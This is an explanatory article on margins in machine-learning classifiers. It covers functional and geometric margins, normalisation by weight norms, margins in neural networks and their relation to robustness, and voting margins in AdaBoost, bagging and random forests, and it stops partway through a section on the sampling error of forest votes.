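# Functional margin and voting margin as measures of a classifier's confidence and correctness

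## The margin of one example: label times score

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that assigns one of a few labels to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. Many classifiers work in two steps: they compute a real number, called the score, and then use it to pick a label. The margin of an example compares the score with the example's true label. Its sign shows whether the two agree, and people commonly read its size as the classifier's confidence. Ensembles, which are classifiers that combine the votes of several others, also have margins. With two classes, an ensemble's margin is the vote weight for the correct label minus the weight against it. People use margins to train several well-known classifiers, to explain in theory why those classifiers do well on new data, and to decide which predictions to trust.

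### Score, label and sign

With two classes, the labels can be written as +1 and −1. The classifier computes a score f(x) for an input x and predicts +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. In a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant, f(x) = w·x + b. In boosting, a method that builds an ensemble one member at a time, the score is a weighted sum of the members' votes. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary.

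An example is a pair (x, y) of an input x and its label y. An algorithm uses training examples to fit the classifier. It does not use test examples, so the classifier's error rate on them estimates its error rate on future cases. Training and test examples both have margins because both have labels.

The functional margin of an example is its label times its score, y f(x). Ma and Ng (2026), in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, define it this way for linear classifiers and write that "a large functional margin represents a confident and a correct prediction". Mohri (2018), in *Foundations of machine learning*, calls the same product the "confidence margin". Hastie (2009), in *Boosting and Additive Trees*, calls it the "margin" and compares its role to that of the residual y − f(x) in regression.

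A spam filter uses the label +1 for spam and gives four spam emails scores of +3, +0.2, −0.2 and −3. Each email's label is +1, so its margin equals its score. The last column shows what the margin would be if the email were legitimate.

| Score f(x) | Predicted label | Margin when y = +1 | Usual reading when y = +1 | Margin when y = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1 | +3 | correct and confident | −3 |
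| +0.2 | +1 | +0.2 | correct but hesitant | −0.2 |
| −0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | incorrect but hesitant | +0.2 |
| −3 | −1 | −3 | incorrect and confident | +3 |

The two middle emails have nearly the same score, but the filter gets one right and the other wrong. A small change to the filter could swap these outcomes. The email at −3 is a different kind of error because the filter would need a large change to get it right. A low margin therefore doesn't necessarily mean low confidence. A margin of −3 is lower than one of −0.2, but it is usually read as a sign of more confidence.

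A score of exactly zero has no sign, and authors treat it differently. Ma and Ng predict +1 at zero when they define their classifier, but some pages later predict +1 only if the score is greater than zero. Mason, Bartlett and colleagues also choose +1 in *Boosting Algorithms as Gradient Descent*. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) choose −1 in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* and call the choice "not important". Mohri counts a zero margin as an error whichever label the example has. Schapire and Singer (1999) consider ensemble members that may abstain by outputting zero in *Improved Boosting Algorithms Using Confidence-rated Predictions*.

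The choice of convention at zero can affect the error count. If the classifier predicts −1 at zero, an example with label −1 and score zero is classified correctly, but it counts as an error under the rule "a margin of zero or less is an error". The two error rates differ by the share of such examples, which is usually negligible for a finely graded score but can be substantial when a few voters with equal weights split evenly. For nonzero scores, the conventions agree that a prediction is correct if the margin is positive and incorrect if it is negative.

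### What the margin needs, and what "correct" means

Since the label y is either +1 or −1, multiplying the score f(x) by it can change the score's sign but not its size, so the size of the margin is |f(x)|. If the filter gives an unlabeled email a score of +3, the margin is either +3 or −3, depending on the email's true label, which the score alone does not determine.

Mohri, and Schapire and Singer, therefore use the word "confidence" for the size of the score and judge correctness by the sign of the product. At the moment of prediction the label is unknown, so only the size of the score is available as a measure of confidence. The signed margin can be computed only once the label is known, and can then be used to identify confident errors.

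"Correct" means agreement with the recorded label. If someone has labeled a spam email as legitimate and the filter gives it a score of +3, the margin is −3 even though the filter is right. Such mistakes are common enough that researchers study them. For example, Mason and colleagues compared boosting algorithms on nine data sets after adding various amounts of label noise.

A negative margin can be unavoidable even when every label is recorded correctly. Two emails with identical features can have different labels, because the features leave out something that matters. The conditional class probability is the probability that an input x has a given label, under the distribution that produces the data. Bartlett and colleagues write η(x) for the probability of the label +1. If η(x) = 0.7, the best prediction is +1, but the margin is still negative in 30% of such cases.

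### Why training raises margins

Bartlett and colleagues point out that, for many classes of functions, it is computationally intractable to fit a classifier by directly minimising its number of errors on the training examples. This number is the total "0–1 loss", which counts 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one. The loss is also flat on both sides of zero, so a slight adjustment of the weights usually leaves it unchanged, and the algorithm cannot use it to decide how to adjust them.

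Many methods therefore minimise a smoother or at least convex substitute that depends on the example only through its margin. Writing m for the margin y f(x), the three best-known are:

- the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which belongs to the support vector machine, a classifier that seeks a boundary far from the training examples;
- the exponential loss, e^(−m), which belongs to AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm;
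- the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), which belongs to logistic regression, a classifier that converts its score into a probability.

For the four spam emails they come to:

| Margin m | 0–1 loss | Hinge | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| +0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| −0.2 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| −3 | 1 | 4.00 | 20.09 | 3.05 |

All three losses fall as the margin rises, although the hinge loss is flat once the margin reaches 1. The email classified correctly but with low confidence, at +0.2, has almost as large a loss as the one misclassified at −0.2, so the algorithm can still reduce the loss by raising the margin on examples it already gets right. Mason and colleagues hold that "any sensible cost function of the margin" decreases in this way. Squared error falls only until the margin reaches 1, then rises again. Because y² = 1, the squared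 error (y − f(x))² equals (1 − m)², which is 4 at margins of both −1 and +3. It therefore penalises a prediction for being too far on the right side, and Hastie considers it generally a poor choice for classification.

A single step of gradient descent, the standard method of moving the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, shows the push on the margin explicitly. Let s be the steepness of the loss at the current margin, meaning how fast the loss falls as m grows, and let r be the step size. For a linear classifier and one example (x, y), the step replaces w by w + r s y x and b by b + r s y. Substituting these into y(w·x + b), and using y² = 1 again, gives

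new margin = m + r s (‖x‖² + 1),

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared features. The added term is never negative. Suppose ‖x‖² = 4, the step size is 0.1, and the loss is logistic. For the email at −0.2 the steepness is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), about 0.55, so the margin rises by 0.1 × 0.55 × 5, or roughly 0.27. One step carries it from −0.2 to about +0.07, and the filter now classifies the email correctly.

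When there are many examples, the step that raises the margin of (x, y) also changes the margin of another example (x′, y′) by r s y y′ (x·x′ + 1), which is negative when the two inputs are alike and their labels differ. Training lowers the average loss, so it may reduce the margin on one example to increase it more on another. This tradeoff depends on the loss function. At a margin of −3, the steepness is 1 for the hinge loss, about 0.95 for the logistic loss and about 20 for the exponential loss, so AdaBoost, which uses the exponential loss, concentrates much more heavily on its worst errors.

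In a simulation in Hastie's chapter, AdaBoost kept increasing margins after it had eliminated all training errors. The inputs were ten independent Gaussian (bell-curve) variables, and the label was +1 if the sum of their squares exceeded 9.34. AdaBoost combined "stumps", decision trees with a single split, and trained on 2,000 examples, with 10,000 more for testing. The training error reached zero after about 250 rounds and stayed there, but the average exponential loss kept falling until the run ended at 400 rounds. Since every training prediction was already correct by then, the loss could fall only because margins were still growing. Some of that growth may be only a change in scale, since multiplying all scores by the same number greater than 1 increases every positive margin without changing any prediction.

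### Three senses of confidence

The literature uses "confident" for at least three properties, and a classifier can have one of them without the others. Calling a score of 3 "more confident" than a score of 0.2 is therefore ambiguous unless we specify which property we mean.

One is robustness, or how much change the decision withstands. Ng and Ma (2019), in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, an earlier edition of the Stanford text, illustrate it with points at different distances from a linear boundary. A small shift of the boundary would reverse the prediction for a point close to it, even if the point is on the correct side, but not for a distant point. Rudin, in *Support Vector Machines*, a set of MIT course notes, likewise argues that large margins make the boundary more "stable". More exactly, a prediction stays the same under any change that moves the score by less than |f(x)|. How large a change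 in the input that allows depends on the scale of the weights, because doubling w and b doubles every score without changing any prediction. Robustness in this sense is a property of the classifier alone, so one can compute it without knowing how often the classifier is right.

In another sense, scores measure confidence if predictions with scores farther from zero are less often wrong. Only the order matters, so scores of 3 and 0.2 are equivalent to scores of 300 and 20. With certain training methods, there is some reason to expect a useful order. When Schapire and Singer assign scores to the leaves of a decision tree, a leaf gets a score near zero if the two labels have about equal weight among its training examples, and a score far from zero if one label strongly predominates. That ties the size of the score to the error rate on the training data. Whether the order holds on new examples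 has to be tested.

In its most demanding sense, confidence is the probability of being right. Ng and Ma introduce margins with this sense in mind, through logistic regression, which converts a score f(x) into a probability that the label is +1 using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))). A score of +3 becomes 0.95 and +0.2 becomes 0.55. Ng and Ma note that the linear classifier they use for support vector machines skips this step and outputs +1 or −1 directly, so a score of 3 from that classifier does not come with a probability.

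A stated probability can be wrong, and the usual test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated classifier gives a prediction a probability of 0.8, the prediction is correct about 80% of the time. (The term "classification-calibrated" in Bartlett and colleagues means something different. Minimising a classification-calibrated loss leads to the correct sign wherever the conditional class probability η(x) differs from one half, but does not guarantee accurate probabilities.) Calibration also does not require the stated probability to match η(x) for each input. If 70% of all emails are spam, a filter that gives every email a 0.7 chance of being spam is perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking them, even though η(x) may be close to 1 for some emails and close to 0 for others.

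A prediction can also withstand a good deal of change without being more likely to be correct. Suppose that the label is +1 with probability 0.6 for every input. A linear classifier can still give some inputs a score of +3, and those predictions are harder to reverse than predictions at +0.2, but both are wrong 40% of the time. A classifier can also rank groups of predictions correctly while being badly calibrated. Suppose that it assigns a 0.99 chance of being right to one group and 0.90 to another, when the true rates are 0.80 and 0.60. Replacing 0.99 with 0.80 and 0.90 with 0.60 would correct the probabilities without changing the order.

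## Why margins are normalised, and what they are divided by

Doubling a linear classifier's w and b doubles every functional margin but changes no prediction. Ma and Ng therefore call the functional margin "not a very good measure of confidence" for such a classifier, since rescaling can make it arbitrarily large without any learning. A normalised margin avoids this problem because it is the functional margin divided by a measure of the classifier's scale, such as a norm of its weights, that doubles whenever the weights do.

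Take w = (3, 4), b = −5 and an example with x = (3, 1) and y = +1. The score is 3×3 + 4×1 − 5 = 8, so the functional margin is 8. The Euclidean length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, and dividing the margin by this length gives 8/5 = 1.6. Doubling w and b gives w = (6, 8) and b = −10. The functional margin rises to 16 and the length of w to 10, but the quotient stays at 1.6.

### The geometric margin as a distance

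The number 1.6 is the distance from x to the decision boundary. To see why, take two points u and v on the boundary. Both have a score of zero, and subtracting one score from the other gives w·(u − v) = 0. The vector w is therefore perpendicular to the boundary, and the shortest way from x to the boundary runs along w. Starting from a point x with a positive score, walk a distance d against the direction of w until the score is zero:

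w·(x − d w/‖w‖) + b = 0.

Since w·w = ‖w‖², this simplifies to f(x) − d‖w‖ = 0, so d = f(x)/‖w‖. In the example, the walk ends at (3, 1) − 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.04, −0.28), where the score is 6.12 − 1.12 − 5 = 0.

Multiplying f(x)/‖w‖ by the label y gives the geometric margin, y f(x)/‖w‖. This is the distance from x to the boundary, with a positive sign if x is on the correct side and a negative sign if it is on the wrong side. The size of the margin measures confidence in the sense of robustness. If it is 1.6, no change to the input shorter than 1.6 can reverse the prediction, but a slightly longer change in the right direction will.

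The intercept b does not belong in the divisor. Dividing by the length of (3, 4, −5), about 7.07, would also cancel the doubling, but the result, 1.13, is not the distance from x to the boundary.

### Other norms and other units

The distance from an input x to the boundary depends on the norm used to measure changes to x, and Euclidean length is only one option. Adding a change δ to x alters a linear score f(x) by w·δ, so reaching the boundary requires w·δ = −f(x). Every norm has a dual norm, which for the weights w is the largest value of w·δ over all changes δ of size at most 1. So |w·δ| is at most the dual norm of w times the size of δ, and some δ reaches that limit. The smallest change that brings x to the boundary therefore has size |f(x)| divided by the dual norm of w. Equivalently, dividing |f(x)| by a norm of w gives the distance to the boundary in the dual of that norm.

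| Size of a change to the input | Divisor | Distance in the example | A nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | Euclidean length of w, 5 | 1.6 | (2.04, −0.28) |
| Largest change in any one feature | Sum of absolute weights, 7 | 8/7, about 1.14 | (1.86, −0.14) |
| Sum of absolute changes | Largest absolute weight, 4 | 2 | (3, −1) |

All three answers are correct, and which one matters depends on the changes one expects. If every feature may be slightly off at once, the relevant distance is 8/7. If errors tend to affect one feature at a time, it is more useful to know that the second feature alone must fall by 2.

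The distance also depends on the units of the features. Suppose the first feature is a length in metres and someone converts it to centimetres. Its value goes from 3 to 300, and changing its weight from 3 to 0.03 keeps the score at 8. But the length of w is now √(0.03² + 4²), or about 4.0, so the geometric margin rises from 1.6 to about 2.0. Every object still gets the same score, but one unit of the first feature is now a centimetre, which barely affects the score, so the shortest path to the boundary runs almost entirely along the second feature.

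A change of units can reverse a comparison between two classifiers. A second classifier with w = (4, 3) and b = −7.5 gives the same example a score of 7.5 and a geometric margin of 1.5, slightly less than the first classifier's 1.6. With the first feature in centimetres, the second classifier's weights are (0.04, 3) and its margin is about 2.5, well above the first classifier's 2.0. People who train support vector machines therefore usually scale the features to similar ranges first.

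### What a single divisor cannot change

The choice of norm or units does not affect the order in which a classifier ranks its examples, because every functional margin is divided by the same positive number s. If two examples have functional margins m₁ and m₂, then m₁ < m₂ exactly when m₁/s < m₂/s. A cut-off of t on the normalised margins therefore selects the same examples as a cut-off of s·t on the functional margins. If the examples with the largest functional margins are no more often right than the others, the same will be true of the examples with the largest margins after dividing by ‖w‖.

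The same holds with more than two labels, where each label has its own score and the classifier predicts the highest-scoring label. The usual measure of confidence is then the top-two gap, which is the highest score minus the second highest. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) point out in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that multiplying all scores by a positive constant doesn't change how examples rank by this gap, but can change how they rank by the probabilities that networks commonly compute from their scores.

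Normalisation matters for both comparing and training classifiers. A margin of 8 from one classifier and 16 from another are not comparable until both are on a common scale. In training, the problem of finding the linear classifier with the largest minimum functional margin has no solution when some classifier gets every training example right, because doubling its w and b always increases that margin. Ma and Ng first fix the scale by requiring ‖w‖ = 1, but this constraint is not convex and standard software cannot handle it. Because w and b can be rescaled freely, they then require the smallest functional margin to be exactly 1 instead. The smallest geometric margin is then 1/‖w‖, and making it as large as possible amounts to minimising ½‖w‖² subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training example, which is the basic support vector machine. If 8 were the smallest functional margin in the example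 above, dividing w and b by 8 would give w = (0.375, 0.5), with length 0.625, and the smallest geometric margin would still be 1/0.625 = 1.6.

To change the ranking, a divisor has to vary from example to example. This already happens in linear classifiers with several labels. The prediction switches from label i to label j where their scores are equal, and the distance to that boundary is

(f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖w_i − w_j‖,

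a formula that Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, state for general dual norms. The divisor depends on the pair of labels. Suppose that one input has a gap of 1.0 between labels whose weight vectors are 2.0 apart, another has a gap of 0.9 between labels whose weight vectors are 0.9 apart, and no third label is closer in either case. The distances are 0.5 and 1.0, so the input with the smaller gap is twice as far from its boundary. The gap is sure to rank inputs by distance only if all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart.

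Liang and colleagues instead divide each label's score by the length of that label's own weights, then subtract the second-highest result from the highest. This can also reorder the examples and even change which label comes first. They call the result a geometric margin, but it compares distances to the surfaces where each label's score is zero. The prediction changes where two labels' scores are equal, so the result is generally not the distance to that boundary.

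### Dividing by the weights of a neural network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a ReLU network without intercepts, doubling the weights of one layer doubles the score, and doubling the weights of all L layers multiplies it by 2^L. The score is then called homogeneous of order L in the weights. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) therefore define the normalised margin as the smallest functional margin on the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the list of all the weights.

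When each layer scales separately, they consider it better to divide by the product of the layers' norms. Suppose a network has two layers, each of norm 1. Multiplying the first layer by 4 and dividing the second by 4 leaves every score unchanged, and the product of the norms is still 4 × ¼ = 1. But ‖θ‖² rises from 2 to about 16.1, so a margin divided by ‖θ‖² falls to about an eighth of its value even though the classifier has not changed.

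Normalising helps to check whether margins that keep growing after the last training error, as in Hastie's simulation of boosting, grow only in scale. In homogeneous networks, the normalised margin can grow too. Lyu and Li study gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, with the exponential or logistic loss, once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. They prove that from then on the weights grow without limit, while a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases and approaches the normalised margin. The direction of the weights eventually meets the first-order conditions for maximising the normalised margin, though for a deep network this does not guarantee that the margin is the largest possible.

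The normalised margin can grow very slowly. When Lyu and Li trained a network on images of handwritten digits with a constant step size, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012.

An earlier and influential divisor uses the spectral norm of each layer, which is the largest factor by which the layer's matrix can lengthen a vector. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, multiply the spectral norms of all layers together and include correction factors for the weights and the size of the inputs. They derived this divisor from a bound on the error on new examples. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes normalisation as critical for such a bound to be valid, because the weights can be rescaled.

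To show what the division adds, they trained the image classifier AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. The raw margins of the two networks had similar distributions. After division, the network trained on random labels had visibly smaller margins, as one would expect for a harder task. The weights kept growing during training, but the distribution of normalised margins stabilised.

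The product of spectral norms, K, is a natural divisor because it limits how steep the score can be. A ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so a change of length ε in the input changes the output by at most Kε, which makes K a Lipschitz constant of the network. A two-class score f therefore cannot reach zero at any point closer to x than |f(x)|/K. For a linear classifier this is the exact distance to the boundary, but for a deeper network it is only a lower bound.

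With several labels, the prediction can flip only if the top two scores become equal. The smallest change that closes a gap g lowers one score and raises the other by g/2, which is a change of length g/√2 in the list of scores. Kalita and Singh (2026) use this in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* to prove that an input change of length ε cannot cause a flip if the gap is larger than √2 Kε. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) treats the last layer separately and proves that, if the earlier layers never increase the distance between two inputs, the gap divided by ‖w_i − w_j‖ is a lower bound on the whole network's distance to a flip. For a linear classifier, this quotient is the exact distance.

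*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) still measures a network's overall sensitivity with the spectral norms of its layers, and the training method in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) is designed to produce a high ratio of margin to sensitivity. But a divisor computed from the weights alone is the same for every example, so by the argument above it cannot change how the network ranks its examples.

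### Why a large score can lie close to the boundary

A small network with one input shows how score and distance come apart:

f(x) = −8 + 1000 max(0, x) − 1000 max(0, x − 0.016).

The score is −8 up to x = 0, rises to +8 at x = 0.016, and stays there. The boundary is at x = 0.008. The inputs x = 0.02 and x = 5 both have a score of 8, but the first is 0.012 from the boundary and the second is 4.992, over 400 times as far. Dividing both scores by the same number leaves them equal, so it can't show this difference. Dividing by the steepest slope, 1000, gives a lower bound of 0.008 on both distances. Dividing by the product of the layer norms, √2 × 1000√2 = 2000, gives a weaker bound of 0.004.

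A linear classifier has the same slope everywhere, but a network can be flat around an input and steep a short way off, so the size of its score does not show how far away the boundary is. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes the gap between output scores from the margin, which it defines as a distance in input space.

Having many inputs adds to the problem even when the classifier is linear. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If a linear classifier gives each of them a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, the absolute weights sum to about 307. Moving every pixel value by 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, each in the direction that lowers the score, is barely visible but reduces a score of 8 to about zero, where the prediction flips.

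A natural remedy is to divide by the slope at the input. Near x, the score after a small change δ is approximately f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ, where the gradient ∇f(x) lists the slopes with respect to each feature. Treating this approximation as a linear classifier gives an estimated distance to the boundary of |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖. This divisor varies between examples, so it can change their ranking. *Neural Expansion* (2026) derives an exact formula for the distance along a given direction. The formula has an extra term for everything the linear approximation leaves out, and the estimate is accurate only when that term is small. In the one-input network, the slope at x = 0.02 is zero, so the estimated distance is infinite even though the boundary is 0.012 away.

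The estimate is more accurate when the boundary is close and the function is nearly linear between the input and the boundary. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) reports a test of the estimate on ReLU networks, using 200 test inputs that lay between the decision boundaries of two functions. The estimate was typically accurate even for the smallest network, with 938 parameters, and improved up to the largest, with 6.4 million. Inputs between two similar boundaries tend to be near both, so the test favours the estimate.

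Many modern networks also contain layers that undermine the limit on steepness. Batch normalisation, the best-known type, rescales each feature across a batch of inputs to a fixed size, which magnifies tiny features. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, prove that such layers can make a network's sensitivity grow exponentially with depth, even if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of 1. They construct classifiers whose margin on a certain input stays above a fixed positive value at every depth, while the change needed to flip the prediction shrinks exponentially. This happens because the input's features are linearly dependent, and a tiny change that breaks the dependence adds a new direction, which each layer magnifies.

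The theorem describes a worst case. In the same group's simulations, sensitivity to small random changes hardly grew with depth. The theorem also treats a whole batch as the input and normalises it with its own statistics, whereas deployed networks normally use averages stored during training. Still, a test on a trained 56-layer CIFAR-10 network was consistent with the theorem. Noise that added new directions to an image lowered accuracy and margins much more than equally strong noise that stayed within the directions already present.

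### How normalised margins behave in tests

Batch normalisation also invalidates comparisons of normalised margins between networks. Multiplying the weights before a batch normalisation layer by ten leaves every score unchanged, because the layer cancels the change, but it makes the product of the norms ten times larger and the normalised margin ten times smaller. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, prove that a suitable training schedule can inflate the weights this way while the network computes the same function at every step.

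Ordinary changes in training can also make norms a poor guide to test error. Zhang and Louis trained a 50-layer network on images of clothing and tracked its path norm, which combines the weights along all routes from input to output, both on its own and divided by the margin. With one common training algorithm and few examples, the path norm was about 100,000. With another algorithm, Adam, it was about 0.1, and reducing Adam's step size brought it back to 100,000 or more. The test error barely changed. Dividing by the margin did not help, because the ratio changed along with the norm.

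Zhang and Louis discuss the objection that training algorithms produce different classifiers, so a good measure should differ between them. They reply that a measure should change when, and only when, the predictions change. Their results do not contradict the earlier findings on AlexNet, since Bartlett and colleagues had switched off batch normalisation and kept the training method fixed. The results do suggest that it is safest to compare normalised margins between networks of the same design, trained in the same way. Some normalised measures may be more dependable. One in *The Price of Robustness* (2026), based on score margins, rose with network width much as test accuracy did, but varying the width is a different test from changing the training algorithm.

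Within a single network, the top-two gap is useful in practice if it ranks inputs in the same order as their true distances. Computing exact distances is infeasible for deep networks, so Ngnawé and colleagues estimated them with an attack that searches for the nearest input with a different prediction, where distance is the largest change to any pixel value. They tested 32 networks trained to resist such changes, on 10,000 test images each, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A τ of 0.75 means that seven out of eight pairs are in the same order. The networks' values ranged from 0.28 to 0.85, and 30 of the 32 were at least 0.68.

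So the gap is often a good guide to distance in networks trained for robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues did not claim this for ordinary networks, where nearly every input is close to a boundary. They note that a limit on the slope does not guarantee that inputs ranked by gap are in the same order as inputs ranked by distance. They suggest that the two orders match when the layers before the last roughly preserve distances towards the boundary, up to a constant factor. For the two networks with the weakest agreement, they trained a small additional network that used the features in the last layer to predict the distance. This raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other.

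Even an exact distance might not predict which everyday changes flip a prediction. Kalita and Singh tested four standard image classifiers on mildly altered CIFAR-10 images. Brightening the images by 10% moved them an average Euclidean distance of 19.1 and flipped 2.8% of predictions. JPEG compression moved them an average of only 9.3 but flipped 21.7%, so the direction of a change evidently mattered more than its length.

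They therefore avoid Lipschitz constants. On a separate set of images, which need no labels, they measure how far the scores move under six such alterations and set the threshold at a high quantile of √2 times the largest movement. If new images come from the same source, the chance that an image has a gap above the threshold and still flips is at most a level chosen in advance. The observed rate stayed at or below that level in all 84 runs.

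Kalita and Singh also tested whether this sensitivity helps to identify errors. Among unaltered images with about the same top-two gap, they tried to separate correct predictions from wrong ones by how much the scores moved. Given a random correct prediction and a random wrong one, this method ranked them in the right order only 51.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Dividing each gap by the input's own sensitivity may therefore make it a better measure of robustness, but would probably do little to show which predictions are correct.

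## The voting margin of an ensemble

An ensemble's margin has a natural divisor, unlike a neural network's, for which no single choice is obviously right. The ensemble's score is a weighted sum of votes, so dividing by the total weight turns the margin into a difference between two shares of the vote. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) defined the voting margin this way in *Boosting the Margin* and gave it the usual interpretation as a measure of confidence. The meaning of that confidence depends partly on how the voters were produced.

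### How three methods produce voters and weights

Bagging, random forests and AdaBoost typically use decision trees as voters. A decision tree tests an input's features one after another until it reaches a leaf, which carries a label.

Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", trains the same algorithm many times on altered copies of the training set. In the version introduced by *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996), each copy has as many examples as the original, drawn at random with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. With N examples, the chance that all N draws miss a given one is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 0.37 when N is large. Each trained classifier gets one vote, and the label with the most votes wins. On a letter-recognition task, 50 bagged decision trees had a test error of 6.4%, against 12.6% for a single tree.

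Random forests add a second source of variety. In the forests tested in *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001), each tree trains on its own random sample of the data, and at each split the algorithm considers only a small random group of features, sometimes just one. The trees grow to full size and again have one vote each. The aim is to make the trees' errors less alike without making each tree much less accurate.

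AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire (1995) presented in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, builds its voters in sequence and gives them unequal votes. Every training example has a weight, and at first all these weights are equal and sum to one. In each round the algorithm trains a voter, adds up the weight ε of the examples that this voter gets wrong, and sets the voter's own weight to

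α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).

It then multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by e^α, divides the weight of every other example by e^α, and rescales the weights to sum to one again. If ε = 0.1, then α is about 1.10 and e^α is 3. The total weight of the misclassified examples rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the total weight of the others falls from 0.9 to 0.3. After rescaling, each group has half the weight, so a new voter that repeated the old one's answers would do no better than chance.

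Suppose the classifiers from three rounds have errors of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. Their vote weights are then about 1.10, 0.42 and 0.20, which sum to 1.72. The first classifier has 64% of the total weight, so its prediction always decides the vote.

### Votes for minus votes against

With two labels, each voter h gives an answer h(x) of +1 or −1. Let its vote weight be a_h, with no weight negative and all of them summing to one. The ensemble's score f(x) is the sum of a_h h(x) over all voters, and its margin on an example (x, y) is

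y f(x) = Σ a_h · y h(x).

The product y h(x) is +1 if the voter is right and −1 if it is wrong. Each voter that is right therefore adds its weight to the sum, and each voter that is wrong subtracts its weight:

y f(x) = (weight for the correct label) − (weight against it).

Larsen and Schalburg (2025) use this identity to define the margin of a voting classifier in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*. Since the two weights sum to one, either determines the margin. If the correct label's vote share is p, the margin is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so p = (1 + margin)/2. A margin of 0 corresponds to a share of 50%, and a margin of 0.3 to 65%.

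AdaBoost's raw weights α do not sum to one, so the voting margin is the functional margin divided by the sum of their absolute values. Absolute values are needed because a voter with ε above one half gets a negative weight, which is equivalent to a voter that gives the opposite answers with a positive weight. The division matters because the sum keeps growing as voters join. In the three-round example, a training example that the first voter gets right has a raw margin of 1.10 and a voting margin of 1. If the second voter also gets it right, the raw margin rises to 1.52, but the voting margin stays at 1 because the vote is still unanimous.

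The sum of absolute weights is one of the norms from the previous section, with the voters' answers as the features. Schapire and colleagues consider it better suited than the Euclidean norm to features that all have a similar maximum range, as votes do. Dividing by it also makes the margin easier to interpret. Suppose 100 voters each have a raw weight of 1 and 65 of them are right, so the functional margin is 30. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 100, gives 0.3, which is the difference between the shares of right and wrong votes. Dividing by the Euclidean norm, 10, gives 3, which is not a difference between vote shares.

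### How much of the vote has to change

Suppose 100 equal voters split 65 to 35 in favour of the correct label. Each voter who switches to the wrong label lowers the margin by 0.02, because the correct side loses 0.01 and the other side gains 0.01. After 15 switches the vote is tied at 50 to 50, and a 16th makes it 49 to 51, so the prediction is wrong.

Moving a weight of w from the correct label to the wrong one lowers the margin by 2w, so reversing a correct prediction requires moving a weight of more than half the margin. Likewise, correcting a wrong prediction with a margin of −0.3 requires moving more than 0.15 of the weight to the correct label. Removing a voter has half the effect of switching its vote, because the other label gains nothing. In the 65–35 vote, removing 30 voters for the correct label produces a tie, and removing 31 reverses the result.

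The rule is about weight, and a small number of voters can hold that weight. In the AdaBoost example, suppose the first voter is right and the other two are wrong. The margin is 0.637 − 0.363, or about 0.27, close to that of the 65–35 vote. But one voter can reverse this decision, while the 100 equal voters can lose any 15 without a reversal.

The same limit applies to changes in the weights as to changes in the answers. If every voter keeps its answer, reversing the prediction requires shifting more than half the margin in weight from the voters on one side to those on the other. Schapire and colleagues rely on this kind of stability when they argue that an ensemble with large margins on training examples is likely to do well on new ones.

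The voting margin measures how robust a prediction is to changes in the votes, but a small change in the input can change many votes at once. Suppose that all 100 voters are stumps that test whether the same feature exceeds 5. At a value of 5.001 the vote is unanimous for one class, and at 4.999 it is unanimous for the other. An input with a margin of 1 can therefore lie right beside the decision boundary, because a tree's output jumps at its thresholds and many trees may have thresholds close together. The prediction's robustness to a change in the input depends on how many votes that change would move.

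In bagging, the voters differ only because they trained on different random copies of the data, so their agreement shows how little the answer depends on which examples a copy includes. Agreement can be high for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, gives an input the label of the most similar training example. That example is in about 63% of the copies, so its label gets at least about 63% of the votes, and with two labels every margin is at least about 0.26 in absolute value. When Breiman bagged nearest-neighbour classifiers on a set of radar measurements with two labels, the error was 36.5%, the same as without bagging.

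### The sampling error of a vote

The trees of a random forest are drawn at random, so another run on the same data would produce different trees and a slightly different margin. Breiman proves that the vote shares converge as the number of trees grows. An example's margin in a forest of T trees is therefore an estimate of m, the margin it would have with infinitely many trees.

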